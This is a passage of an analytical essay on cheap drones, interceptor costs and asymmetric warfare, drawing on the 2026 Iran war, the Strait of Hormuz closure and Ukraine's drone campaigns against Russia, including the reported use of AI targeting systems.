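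A drone that gets past the defences doesn't always hit anything. On the night of 2 November, Russia launched 193 drones and Ukraine stopped 154. That left 39, but Ukraine recorded strikes at only 26 places. Several drones may have struck the same place, but others probably crashed or missed. If so, the formula understates the cost of a hit.

Nobody has published figures this good for the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress that they and their partners had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones in the first 38 days. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts only about 4,400 launched by Iran over almost the same period. Dividing the first figure by the second would give an interception rate above 100%. Cooper may have included drones from Iran's allies.

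### What happened to Patriot and THAAD stocks

The Iran war drained American stocks of interceptors. Besides Patriots, American forces fired Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) missiles, which stop ballistic missiles farther away and higher up and can cost $12 million each. CSIS estimates that the United States began the war with about 2,200 modern Patriots and 452 THAAD missiles. By late July 2026 it had about 800 of those Patriots and 250 THAAD missiles left, as Korte (2026) reports in Stars and Stripes.

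The Pentagon keeps the real numbers secret, and other estimates differ. Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (*US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, 2026) cite unnamed sources who say that nearly 80% of the THAAD missiles had been used, but only about half of the Patriots. A week earlier, three sources told Winkie and Cohen (*US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle with permanent end to Iran war*, 2026) that CSIS's estimates were close to the government's internal figures. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that between half and two-thirds of the stock of certain interceptors has been used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). It is therefore fairly certain that roughly half or more of the Patriots have been used, but the THAAD figure could be far too high or far too low.

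American forces fired their best interceptors mainly at ballistic missiles, so cheap drones did not directly cause most of this loss. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, sees no good alternative to these interceptors against ballistic missiles. CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, although Gulf states may have done so in the first days. The 114-to-1 exchange in the worked example is therefore a poor guide to how the United States fought. A weaker state with only drones could not count on using up American Patriots the way ballistic missiles did.

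American commanders began to ration what remained. Winkie and Cohen relay a report that commanders were letting some Iranian projectiles fall on empty parts of American bases. For much of August, American forces did not use their most advanced missiles when Iran attacked oil tankers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Before President Trump called off strikes on Iran at the start of that month, military advisers had raised concerns including the shortage and Gulf governments' fear of retaliation.

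Refilling the stock of interceptors will take years. In July the Army gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 Patriot interceptors through fiscal year 2032. The company plans to raise yearly output of PAC-3s from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and of THAAD missiles from 96 to 400. But about half of each year's Patriots go to allies, and Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reported in November that the Pentagon was receiving only about 20 a month. At that pace, replacing the roughly 1,400 it had used by July would take almost six years. THAAD deliveries stopped in August 2023 and should resume by April 2027.

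Money alone can't speed up Patriot missile production much. Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst, told the BBC that a missile funded today would arrive in three to five years, according to Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). One cause of delay is the supply of a special rayon fibre that protects the PAC-3's motor from heat. Only one company, based in France, makes an approved version, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Știrile ProTV's *De ce nu pot SUA să producă mai multe rachete Patriot*, and its new production line should open in 2028.

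Ukraine is in a much worse position. It had ten Patriot missiles left on 7 October, according to a Ukrainian official cited by Fakti.bg. It had been receiving about 12 a month, and Zelensky says it needs around 150.

### Lasers, microwaves and jamming

A laser destroys drones using electricity, so it can't run out of missiles, and each shot should cost very little. Israel has used one against Iranian drones, and The Irish Times reports an expected cost per interception of "almost zero". That figure excludes the price of the laser itself. A laser also has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and cloud and dust weaken the beam. Each laser protects only the area around it, so a country with many refineries would need many lasers.

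Microwave weapons damage a drone's electronics and can affect several drones at once, but only at short range. Jammers drown out the signals a drone uses to navigate or receive orders, so they do little against a drone that can guide itself. The Indian Express notes that all three methods generally cost less than missiles, but that their results vary and some can disrupt civilian infrastructure.

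Of jamming, lasers and microwave weapons, only jamming was clearly a routine part of a large defence by late 2026. Ukraine's General Staff said in November that it had used aircraft, missiles, jamming, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones against Russian drones. It didn't mention lasers or microwave weapons. It counts jammed drones together with those shot down, so its figures don't show how many drones jamming stopped.

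### Why the ratio can mislead

A rich defender can afford to spend more than its attacker. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that replacing the interceptors the United States had used by 1 August would cost $13.1 billion, less than 1% of Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's Missile Defense Project, told Fox News that "capacity is even more important than cheap". He has a point, because the United States has the money for 1,400 new Patriot interceptors but could not get them right away.

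The ratio also leaves out the damage the drone would have done. In the invented port example, the leading state expected $40 billion of damage from the ten thousand drones that survived its first strike. If it bought enough interceptor drones to stop 90% of them instead of 80%, its expected loss would halve to $20 billion. Two $15,000 interceptors for each surviving drone would cost $300 million. But interceptor drones have a short range, and the neighbour could send everything at any one of, say, ten industrial areas, so the leading state might need a full set at each. That would cost $3 billion, which is more than four times the $700 million the neighbour paid for all twenty thousand drones but far less than the $20 billion of damage it would prevent.

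Similar reasoning can justify firing a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone heading for a crowded barracks. But that missile then can't be used against a ballistic missile the following week, so a state with few Patriots has to value each one at much more than its price.

The defender can also attack the drones before they take off. Karako argues that a war of this kind "really comes down to how quickly you can stop the launches". Iran fired more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war, and after a week its launches had fallen by 83%. American and Israeli bombing of launchers and stores probably explains much of that fall, but Iran may also have been saving drones for later. The bombing was also an expensive defence. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets of all kinds in 39 days, and Iran could still launch attacks that summer.

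## Ukraine's drones against a larger army and navy

Ukraine is the main test of whether cheap weapons can stop a stronger state. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and about nine times its economic output. Ukraine had few armed drones at the time, so the war can't show whether a large drone force would have deterred the invasion. Ukraine stopped the first advance on Kyiv mainly with artillery, infantry and anti-tank missiles, and drones became its main weapon only later.

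### Small drones at the front

Most of Ukraine's armed drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which usually cost a few hundred dollars each. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a single soldier. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so both fly some drones on a thin fibre-optic cable instead. The cable could reach up to 10 kilometres, according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*.

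*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article on uncrewed warfare, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made more than two million drones in 2024 and aimed to make over four million in 2025. By 2026 Ukraine was using about 10,000 FPV drones a day, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. At that rate it would use 3.65 million a year, which at an assumed $500 each would cost about $1.8 billion, roughly the price of 430 Patriot interceptors.

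Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Each hit therefore takes 2.5 to 5 drones on average. At the assumed price of $500 per drone, that costs at most $2,500, while the target may be a tank worth millions.

To break through a defended line, an army normally gathers tanks and infantry opposite a weak point, attacks there and sends more troops through the gap. Drones make gathering them very dangerous, because a reconnaissance drone can spot the vehicles many kilometres from the front and attack drones can arrive within minutes. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the fighting, calls the area where this happens the kill zone. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026)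 put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometres in May. ISW's November estimate was 20 to 40 kilometres, according to Mediafax's *ISW demontează mitul victoriei inevitabile a Rusiei în Ucraina*. Russian infantry often cross this zone on foot in groups of one to three, hiding in undergrowth and ruins, and some units wait weeks for reinforcements that never arrive.

Ukrainian commanders and Western officials often attribute 70% or more of Russian casualties to drones. For equipment, Watling and Reynolds credited small drones with 60–70% of the Russian systems damaged or destroyed. Journalists who analysed a leaked Russian registry found that explosions or shrapnel had caused 177,009 of 194,885 recorded combat deaths, or 91%, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*. This is consistent with the 70% figure but doesn't confirm it, because shells and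 mines also kill by explosion and shrapnel.

FPV drones slowed the Russian army for years without stopping it. Russia took about 4,850 square kilometres in 2025, when the kill zone already existed. In the first ten months of 2026 it gained only about 120, according to *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. George Barros, an ISW analyst, attributes the change to Ukraine's midrange strikes on supply routes. In 2025 Russian lorries could drive to within about 30 kilometres of the front with little fear of attack. Late that year Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian radars and anti-aircraft missiles, which let its drones fly deeper. By May 2026, video geolocated by analysts showed drones hitting tanker lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front. The drones Ukraine uses for these strikes include the Hornet, a cheap American-made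 model.

It also helped that Ukraine hunted down pilots from Rubikon, Russia's elite drone force, and that SpaceX cut off Russian troops' access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. ISW thinks the loss of Starlink helped Ukraine but was not the main reason for its success.

### Sea drones and missiles in the Black Sea

At the start of the war, Russian warships blockaded Ukraine's ports and threatened a landing near Odesa. Ukraine had scuttled its only large warship to keep Russia from capturing it, and had almost nothing left to fight with at sea. In April 2022 it sank the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with two anti-ship missiles fired from land.

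That October, Ukraine attacked Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in occupied Crimea, with sea drones. These are small, low boats that operators steer remotely by camera and satellite link. CSIS reports that they can avoid radar and carry 500 to 700 pounds of explosives into a harbour. The best-known model, the Magura V5, costs roughly $250,000.

In September 2023 Ukraine used British and French cruise missiles to wreck a landing ship and badly damage a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol, and then hit the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Within weeks Russia had moved many of its most valuable ships to Novorossiysk, more than 300 kilometres further east. Early in 2024, sea drones sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship in under five weeks. By then Ukraine claimed to have sunk or disabled about a third of the fleet, a count that includes damaged ships Russia might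 repair. The Hoover Institution essay's claim that Ukraine has "destroyed" the fleet is too strong, since the fleet can still fire cruise missiles from the eastern Black Sea.

The effect on trade is easier to check. In July 2023 Russia withdrew from a United Nations-brokered deal that had let Ukraine export grain, and threatened ships bound for Ukrainian ports. The next month Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the western coast. By early 2024 its seaborne exports were close to their pre-war level. Ukraine had kept Russia from controlling this traffic, even though it had no conventional fleet.

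Geography and outside help made Ukraine's success at sea easier. Its export route soon reaches the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. Turkey closed its straits to warships from countries at war, so Russia couldn't bring in replacements from its other fleets. Some of the most damaging strikes used missiles that Ukraine could not have built itself. A weaker state on an open ocean, facing a fleet that can replace its losses, would probably achieve less with the same drone boats.

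Russia put barriers across harbour mouths and sent aircraft to hunt Ukraine's sea drones. Ukraine responded by fitting some of them with air-to-air missiles, which shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters in May 2025. These were the first fighters a sea drone is known to have destroyed. Sea drones still can't protect Ukraine's ports from drones and missiles launched from land, and Russia has kept bombing the docks. Ukraine can stop Russian warships from blockading Odesa, but it can't use its sea drones to land an army in Crimea.

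### Operation Spiderweb and the refinery strikes

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from inside Russia. Ukraine's security service had smuggled the drones in and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried close to the bases. Operators opened the roofs remotely and flew the drones at parked bombers, some of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine called the attack Operation Spiderweb and said it had taken 18 months to prepare.

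Ukraine said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Satellite image analysts also found roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. The confirmed losses are between a quarter and a third of what Ukraine claimed, though Ukraine's count of aircraft "hit" may include lightly damaged ones.

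Losing even ten bombers is serious for Russia because it no longer builds those models. But the raid did not stop the bombing, and within a week Russia launched hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine would also struggle to repeat the raid now that Russian guards know to look inside lorries. The operation is better evidence that a weaker state can hide drones than that it can stop a stronger state's attacks. In the invented port example, the neighbour also hides its drones, keeping them in lorries and barns.

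Since early 2024 Ukraine has sent long-range drones against Russian refineries. It often aims at the tall columns that separate crude oil into fuels, because Western sanctions make those columns hard to replace. Industry sources told Reuters that Russian refineries had processed only about 3% less oil in 2025, because they had spare capacity and repaired many units quickly. The drop was that small even though one estimate had 38% of Russia's refining capacity idle in late September, partly because of ordinary maintenance.

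The strikes became more damaging in 2026. ABC Color's *El frente ucraniano apenas se movió desde las negociaciones de febrero* (2026) reports a notable fall in Russian refining and oil exports but gives no figures. Russia still had fuel to sell in October, when President Trump waived sanctions and agreed to import Russian diesel, according to KIOS's *U.S. envoys meet with Putin in Moscow on Ukraine talks* (2026).

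Strikes on refineries can serve as denial if they leave the army short of fuel, or as punishment if they cost the government money and anger drivers. Ukraine has also hit targets less connected to the front, including the warehouses of large online shops and data centres belonging to Yandex, a technology company, and Sberbank, a bank. If these strikes are meant to make Vladimir Putin end the war, they are an attempt at compellence that had not worked by December 2026.

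### The war in late 2026

Russia held about 115,000 square kilometres of Ukraine in November, just under a fifth of the country. It had planned that year to surround the last fortified cities in the eastern Donetsk region by attacking from near Lyman in the north and near Pokrovsk in the south.

Ukraine broke up the northern attack with Operation Vivaldi. Its midrange drones first cut Russian supplies around Lyman. In September its infantry and armoured vehicles advanced while drone units struck the Russian pilots who would have attacked them. By mid-October Ukrainian forces had retaken about 277 square kilometres, according to the general in charge. Mediafax reports that another counterattack, further south, recovered more than 627 square kilometres. Together, those areas are less than 1% of what Russia still holds. Even the Lyman operation took months to prepare, according to a New York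 Times report relayed in Deschide.md's *„Operațiunea Vivaldi”, contraatacul Ucrainei care a surprins Rusia*.

Drones make Russian advances slow and bloody but don't prevent them. In the south, Russia was still attacking the mining city of Dobropillia. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* cites a Ukrainian commander who says Russian troops there outnumber his six to one and Russia has sent about 400 drone teams, a third of Rubikon. Russian forces also overran much of the city of Kostiantynivka in May and June, though Ukrainian soldiers still held parts of it in late November.

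*Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026) estimated about 1.4 million Russian casualties by the middle of the year, including 450,000 deaths. ISW estimates that more than 40,000 Russian soldiers a month have been killed or badly wounded since July. The economist Janis Kluge estimates that about 29,250 people a month signed up between January and August. If both figures are right, Russia is losing soldiers faster than it recruits them, although some of the wounded will return.

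Putin has not treated this as unacceptable. He said in November that he would not soften his territorial demands, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire*. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi that month produced little beyond a prisoner exchange. In early December the American envoy Jared Kushner spoke of "very, very positive progress" with the Europeans and Ukrainians, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's son-in-law hails ‘very positive progress’*. He and his fellow envoy Steve Witkoff then met British, French and German security advisers, as Infostart's *Előrelépést értek el* (2026) reports, but nobody had announced a settlement.

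Some leaders will keep attacking after losses that would have seemed unthinkable before the war, even when they are gaining almost no ground. Putin expected a quick victory in 2022 and might have decided differently had he known how large the losses would be.

### Russian copying, foreign help and AI

Russia now uses the same weapons on a similar scale. Ukraine's General Staff counted 8,836 Russian attack drones on 2 December, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). That is close to Ukraine's own 10,000 a day. Russia has also used drones to attack, as at Pokrovsk, where Rubikon's pilots hit the Ukrainian defenders' supply roads and small groups of infantry worked their way into the weakened positions. ISW says Russia took 22 months to capture the city this way.

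The advantage in drones has shifted quickly between Russia and Ukraine. In February 2026, Magyar Hírlap's *The Times* (2026) relayed a British newspaper's report that Russia had pulled ahead in midrange FPV drones. By May, ISW judged that Ukraine had regained the overall lead in drones, but expected this lead to last only until Russia adapted. A Western specialist quoted by CSIS puts the battlefield learning cycle at six weeks, so a stockpiled model could be out of date within months.

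Ukraine also had help that many weaker states would lack. The United States and Europe have provided hundreds of billions of dollars in aid, along with intelligence, air defences and long-range missiles. Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX's Starlink satellites has been a particular weakness. In 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea for a sea-drone attack. In autumn 2026 Ukraine's access was again uncertain, according to Deschide.md's *Ucraina și Rusia se pregătesc pentru bătlia decisivă din Donbas*. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras in Ukraine's drones come from China, which has restricted exports of some drone parts.

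A state at war with the United States could not expect American satellites or money. It might still get Chinese parts if China wanted the United States to fail, but then it would depend on China's goodwill. Ukraine therefore shows what a smaller country can do with rich backers and a large industry of its own, and a country with only cheap drones could do much less.

The biggest limitation of Ukraine as an example of a state behind in AI is that Russia was not clearly ahead. Ukraine uses AI to search satellite images and drone video for targets. Its Delta software combines video, sensor data and the positions of weapons on one map, and the defence ministry required every unit to use it from August 2025. Some of Ukraine's drones can lock onto a target for the last part of the flight. The United States, Ukraine's most important backer for much of the war, was also the world's leader in AI.

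Russia's main advantages over Ukraine were people, aircraft, missiles and money, so the war mostly tests drones against a larger opponent. A state with far better AI might find drone workshops and pilots that Russia has failed to find, so Ukraine's success is weak evidence of how well its drones would work against such a state.

### Have drones revolutionized war?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks weapons like Ukraine's have greatly changed war. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), he argued that armies used to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many inaccurate, cheap ones. Commercial parts and better software now let them field accurate weapons in large numbers, which he calls precise mass. States that could never afford an air force like America's can buy these weapons too.

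In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues had already disputed the more dramatic claims about drones. They studied drones in Syria, Libya and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and described air warfare as a long competition between hiding and finding. Drones did well against forces with poor air defences, but capable defenders could find them, jam them and shoot them down. Successful use also required skilled operators and expensive supporting systems. The researchers therefore doubted that drones would do much to narrow the gap between strong states and weak ones.

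Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, also sees more continuity than change. His *Back in the Trenches* (2023) compared losses in Ukraine with those of earlier wars and found them less unusual than they looked. Germany, for instance, lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year. Since the First World War, armies have adapted to deadlier weapons by spreading out, using cover, digging in and coordinating infantry, armour and artillery. He thinks doing these things well still matters more than having the latest equipment.

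The number of drones used in 2025 and 2026 supports Horowitz's view. Calcara and colleagues mostly studied larger drones, which armies flew in small numbers and could not easily replace. Losing a few of those can end a campaign, while Ukraine can lose thousands of FPV drones in a day and continue the next morning. Biddle made his comparison when the kill zone was much shallower than it is now. ISW says that bringing armoured vehicles as close to the kill zone as Ukraine did in spring 2026 had been "categorically impossible" a year earlier. Such a change within a year is hard to explain if drones are just another kind of artillery.

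The sceptics can point to how Ukraine regained ground. It destroyed radars and air defences before sending drones deep behind the front, which broadly fits Calcara and colleagues' account. At Lyman it combined drones with infantry and armour, which is close to what Biddle would recommend. Tanks moved again there once Ukraine had suppressed the enemy's drone pilots. The Hoover Institution essay calls drones "a tool of denial, not of control", and nothing in the 2026 fighting contradicts that.

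Drones have made it harder for both Russia and Ukraine to attack, which hurts the side that needs to take ground more. That was usually Russia, but a weaker state trying to recover lost territory would have the same problem. Ukraine retook ground only after long preparation and with some of its best troops.

*Ghost in the Machine* argues that wars for national survival still require large numbers of people, whatever machines armies use. The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. In February 2026 a senior NATO military source said that Ukraine would need at least 250,000 more soldiers, as well as much stronger weapons, to turn the situation around. Ukraine began regaining ground that month, and in October The Kyiv Independent still described its infantry ranks in one critical sector as "very thin, if not empty". Drones evidently replaced some of the missing soldiers, but not the men inside Kostiantynivka,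 many of whom had been there for most of the year with little prospect of evacuation if wounded.

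## Iran's drones, missiles and mines against the United States in 2026

The Iran war is the closest thing so far to a test of cheap weapons against a leading AI power. The United States, which used AI to choose its targets, attacked a country far behind it in almost everything. Iran's economy produces less than $500 billion a year, about a third of the defence budget President Trump has proposed.

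Iran had been preparing for such a war for four decades. After the 1979 revolution it could no longer get spare parts for its American aircraft, so it began building its own drones and ballistic missiles during its war with Iraq in the 1980s (Feldstein, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*, 2026). By 2026 it had 2,500 to 4,000 ballistic missiles, which cost $1–2 million each, and thousands of drones, as many as 80,000 by some experts' estimates.

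### The first 39 days

On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. CSIS's *Iran's Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* describes the American goals as broad and often unclear. They included stopping Iran's nuclear programme, weakening its missiles and conventional forces, and changing the regime. By the time a ceasefire began on 8 April, American forces had carried out more than 13,000 strikes.

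Iran fired back at American bases, Israel and the Gulf states with over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, according to Foreign Affairs. Feldstein gives the same figure for drones but about 1,300 for missiles, perhaps because he leaves out some of the countries Iran fired at.

These attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. Later investigations found damage to at least 228 buildings and pieces of equipment at military sites across the region. Iran destroyed a $540 million radar aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia and a $300 million radar in Jordan that guided THAAD interceptors. It also shot down two dozen Reaper drones, together worth more than $700 million. The losses were embarrassing for the United States but did not stop the bombing.

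Iran did much more damage by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it before the war. Iran declared the strait closed to "hostile" shipping on the first day and enforced the closure with mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. In March American aircraft began a campaign to reopen it, dropping 5,000-pound bombs on fortified missile sites along the coast. American forces also sank 16 minelayers. In early May the US Navy started escorting merchant ships but paused after a day, and normal traffic did not return.

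By then the United States had its own blockade. It began stopping ships to and from Iranian ports on 13 April, after talks in Pakistan failed. Until then Iran could close the strait to others while still exporting its own oil.

### Why the June deal did not last

On 17 June Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran. It waived American sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called "a major concession from Washington". Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium, clear its mines and let merchant ships through without charge for 60 days. The United States was to ease its blockade as traffic recovered and end it within 30 days. The two governments then had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

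WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) traces the collapse to the clause on the strait, which Iran thought let it manage traffic and perhaps charge tolls once the 60 days were over. The United States insisted that passage should stay free, as it had been before the war. It set up another route along Oman's coast, outside Iran's control, and Iran attacked ships that used it.

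American strikes resumed on 7 July, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), and each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. The United States also revoked the oil waivers and, on 14 July, restored the blockade. KIOS's *The U.S. puts a blockade back on Iran* (2026) reports that Trump, despite his own case against tolls, announced a 20% American charge on cargo passing through the strait, then dropped it a day later after Gulf rulers objected.

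The disagreement over tolls was hard to settle by compromise. Control of the strait was Iran's main gain from the war, and a recognised right to charge ships would have made it permanent. If Iran reopened the strait without that right, it would have to threaten another closure to regain its leverage.

In September, negotiators in New York returned to the same exchange. They discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In November, Iran's foreign minister offered a two-day version in which the United States would meet its commitments on the first day and Iran would open the strait on the second.

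By 4 December the two governments were far apart again. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while Trump said he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was working. The Russian weekly Expert relays an NBC report that American and Iranian forces exchanged limited strikes throughout October and November, and that the Trump administration tried not to publicise them.

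### How many ships still cross

About 138 ships a day crossed the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval body that advises merchant ships. Estimates of current traffic vary widely, mainly because many tankers switch off the transponders that broadcast their position, according to *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026). Trackers that rely on those signals miss these tankers, while the US Navy counts the ships it helps through.

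| Dates in 2026 | Ships counted | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Ships in preliminary data from Kpler, a tracking firm | 7, against a ten-day average of 15 |
| 19–20 September | Commodity ships in shipping data | 12 over the weekend, down from 35 the weekend before |
| 1–19 November | Oil, fuel and gas tankers tracked by Vortexa | More than 26 a day |
| 19–21 November | Ships assisted by the US Navy | 38 a day |
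| 22–25 November | Ships assisted by the US Navy | 32 a day |
| 22–25 November | Larger ships crossing without US help, transponders on | 3 in four days |
| Week to 30 November | Commercial ships with transponders on | 5.4 a day, against 84.8 before the war |

The first row comes from Reuters' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026) and the second from Tan. UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily* reports Vortexa's count. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives the figures for 19–25 November, and International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* gives those in the last row. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart cited another estimate, which put traffic in the week to 18 November about 65% below its pre-war level.

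The low figures are therefore a poor guide to how much oil gets out. The navy helps 32 ships a day to cross, which is 23% of the 2025 average, and some others cross without its help. Oil seems to have recovered more than other trade. The analyst Rory Johnston estimates that 10–12 million barrels a day passed through at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). That is roughly half the pre-war flow. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, says it has protected more than 4,000 crossings in recent months. Iran has not closed the strait completely, but the White House's claim that shipping lanes are safe and open is hard to accept.

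Counts of attacks differ too. For November, the British navy's reporting centre listed at least 17, according to CBS News, while Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise* gives at least 22 by the 22nd, and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted 33. More than 30 attacks were reported to the British centre in October, the highest monthly total of the war.

JMIC counted 17 tankers struck in the strait between 1 and 26 November. If about 26 tankers a day crossed throughout that period, Iran or someone acting for it hit roughly one in forty. The risk could be lower, because trackers miss some crossings, or higher, because some captains don't report attacks. Most of the damaged tankers could sail on. But a risk near one in forty would keep many owners away, and about 218 commercial ships were anchored east of the strait in late November.

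### What AI did for the United States

American targeting relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that searches satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort this information and decide what to strike first. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the combined system produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking by importance, and later assessed the results of strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system also recommended weapons, taking account of how many were in stock. It drafted legal justifications as well. Officers then approved or rejected each strike.

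Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) stresses that Claude supported human decisions and was not itself a weapon. It says the military was able to use such a system because of decades of investment and experience. A state that copied the software without the satellites, aircraft and trained staff would get much less from it.

The main benefits were speed and savings in labour. Feldstein reports that in the 2003 Iraq war about 2,000 people worked around the clock to generate about 20,000 strikes, and that by 2020 twenty soldiers using Maven could do as much work. He also quotes a book on Maven that says the United States went from hitting fewer than a hundred targets a day to being able to hit a thousand, and then five thousand with language models.

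American forces didn't get close to that last figure in Iran. They carried out 13,000 strikes over 39 days, or about 333 a day, which is a fifteenth of the claimed capacity. Something other than the speed of choosing targets must have limited the campaign, probably the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting. Iran was still firing in July, but by then Admiral Cooper was telling Washington that his list of targets was "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

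Some of the launchers Iran used had probably escaped detection in tunnels or on lorries, but finding them was only part of the difficulty. Feldstein cites intelligence reports from the spring that Iran had regained the use of most of its missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the strait. American planners presumably knew where many of those sites were, since they had bombed them. AI can add a tunnel entrance to the target list within seconds, but Iranian engineers can still dig it out after the strike.

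Maven helped even less with reopening the strait, which required the United States to remove any mines and persuade shipowners that the next drone or missile would not hit their tanker. The June agreement left the mine clearing to Iran, which in August was considering European help, according to *Iran demands US blockade relief for Hormuz deal, considers European mine-clearing* (Ben Ari, 2026). Central Command says the main routes are now free of mines. Iran regularly claims that tankers have hit mines, but JMIC says no official authority has confirmed this. Unidentified projectiles caused most of the confirmed damage in November. A few surviving launchers are enough for that kind of attack, so destroying most launchers would not make the route safe.

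Fast targeting also had drawbacks. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so it remains unclear how much Maven contributed. A military that strikes faster also runs out of munitions faster. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, asked whether its supply chains could sustain a campaign at that pace for months or years (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

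We can't know how the war would have gone without Maven, but the United States struck Iraq on a similar scale in 2003 with far more staff, so it could probably have bombed Iran heavily without AI, though more slowly at first. Feldstein told O'Connor that American leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Commanders still value Maven, and the number of people using it rose from 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

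The conflict is also an imperfect test of how much an AI lead matters, because Iran had outside help and access to some AI. Feldstein thinks Russian targeting assistance probably made Iran's drones more accurate. In September Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*).

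### From small military losses to large economic ones

Iran could not hit American cities, but its cheapest drones could reach the Gulf states, which host American bases and depend on a few large oil and gas plants. Iranian attacks hit more than 80 energy facilities in the region and severely damaged about a third of them. In Qatar they cut liquefied natural gas shipments by 17%, a loss of about $20 billion a year. That is about thirteen times the combined cost of the radar aircraft, the radar in Jordan and the two dozen Reapers, which was about $1.5 billion.

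Closing the strait spread the harm further. The Houthis had found in the Red Sea that an attacker doesn't need to sink many ships, because owners and insurers can decide to stay away. By late August tanker traffic was down 90%, according to Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*. That estimate may miss tankers sailing with their transponders off, but the closure did raise oil prices, which in early December were still over 30% higher than before the war. Oil is traded on a world market, so American drivers pay more when a refinery in Asia can't get its usual cargo from Kuwait.

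In July, *US, Iran ceasefire unravels* (Gambrell, 2026) had already described those prices as a particular problem for Trump, with congressional elections due in November. His party lost those elections, and O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed. This fits Mack's argument about limited wars better than a drone attack on American refineries would have, because Iran made the war more damaging for the United States without giving the American public a reason to feel that its survival was at stake.

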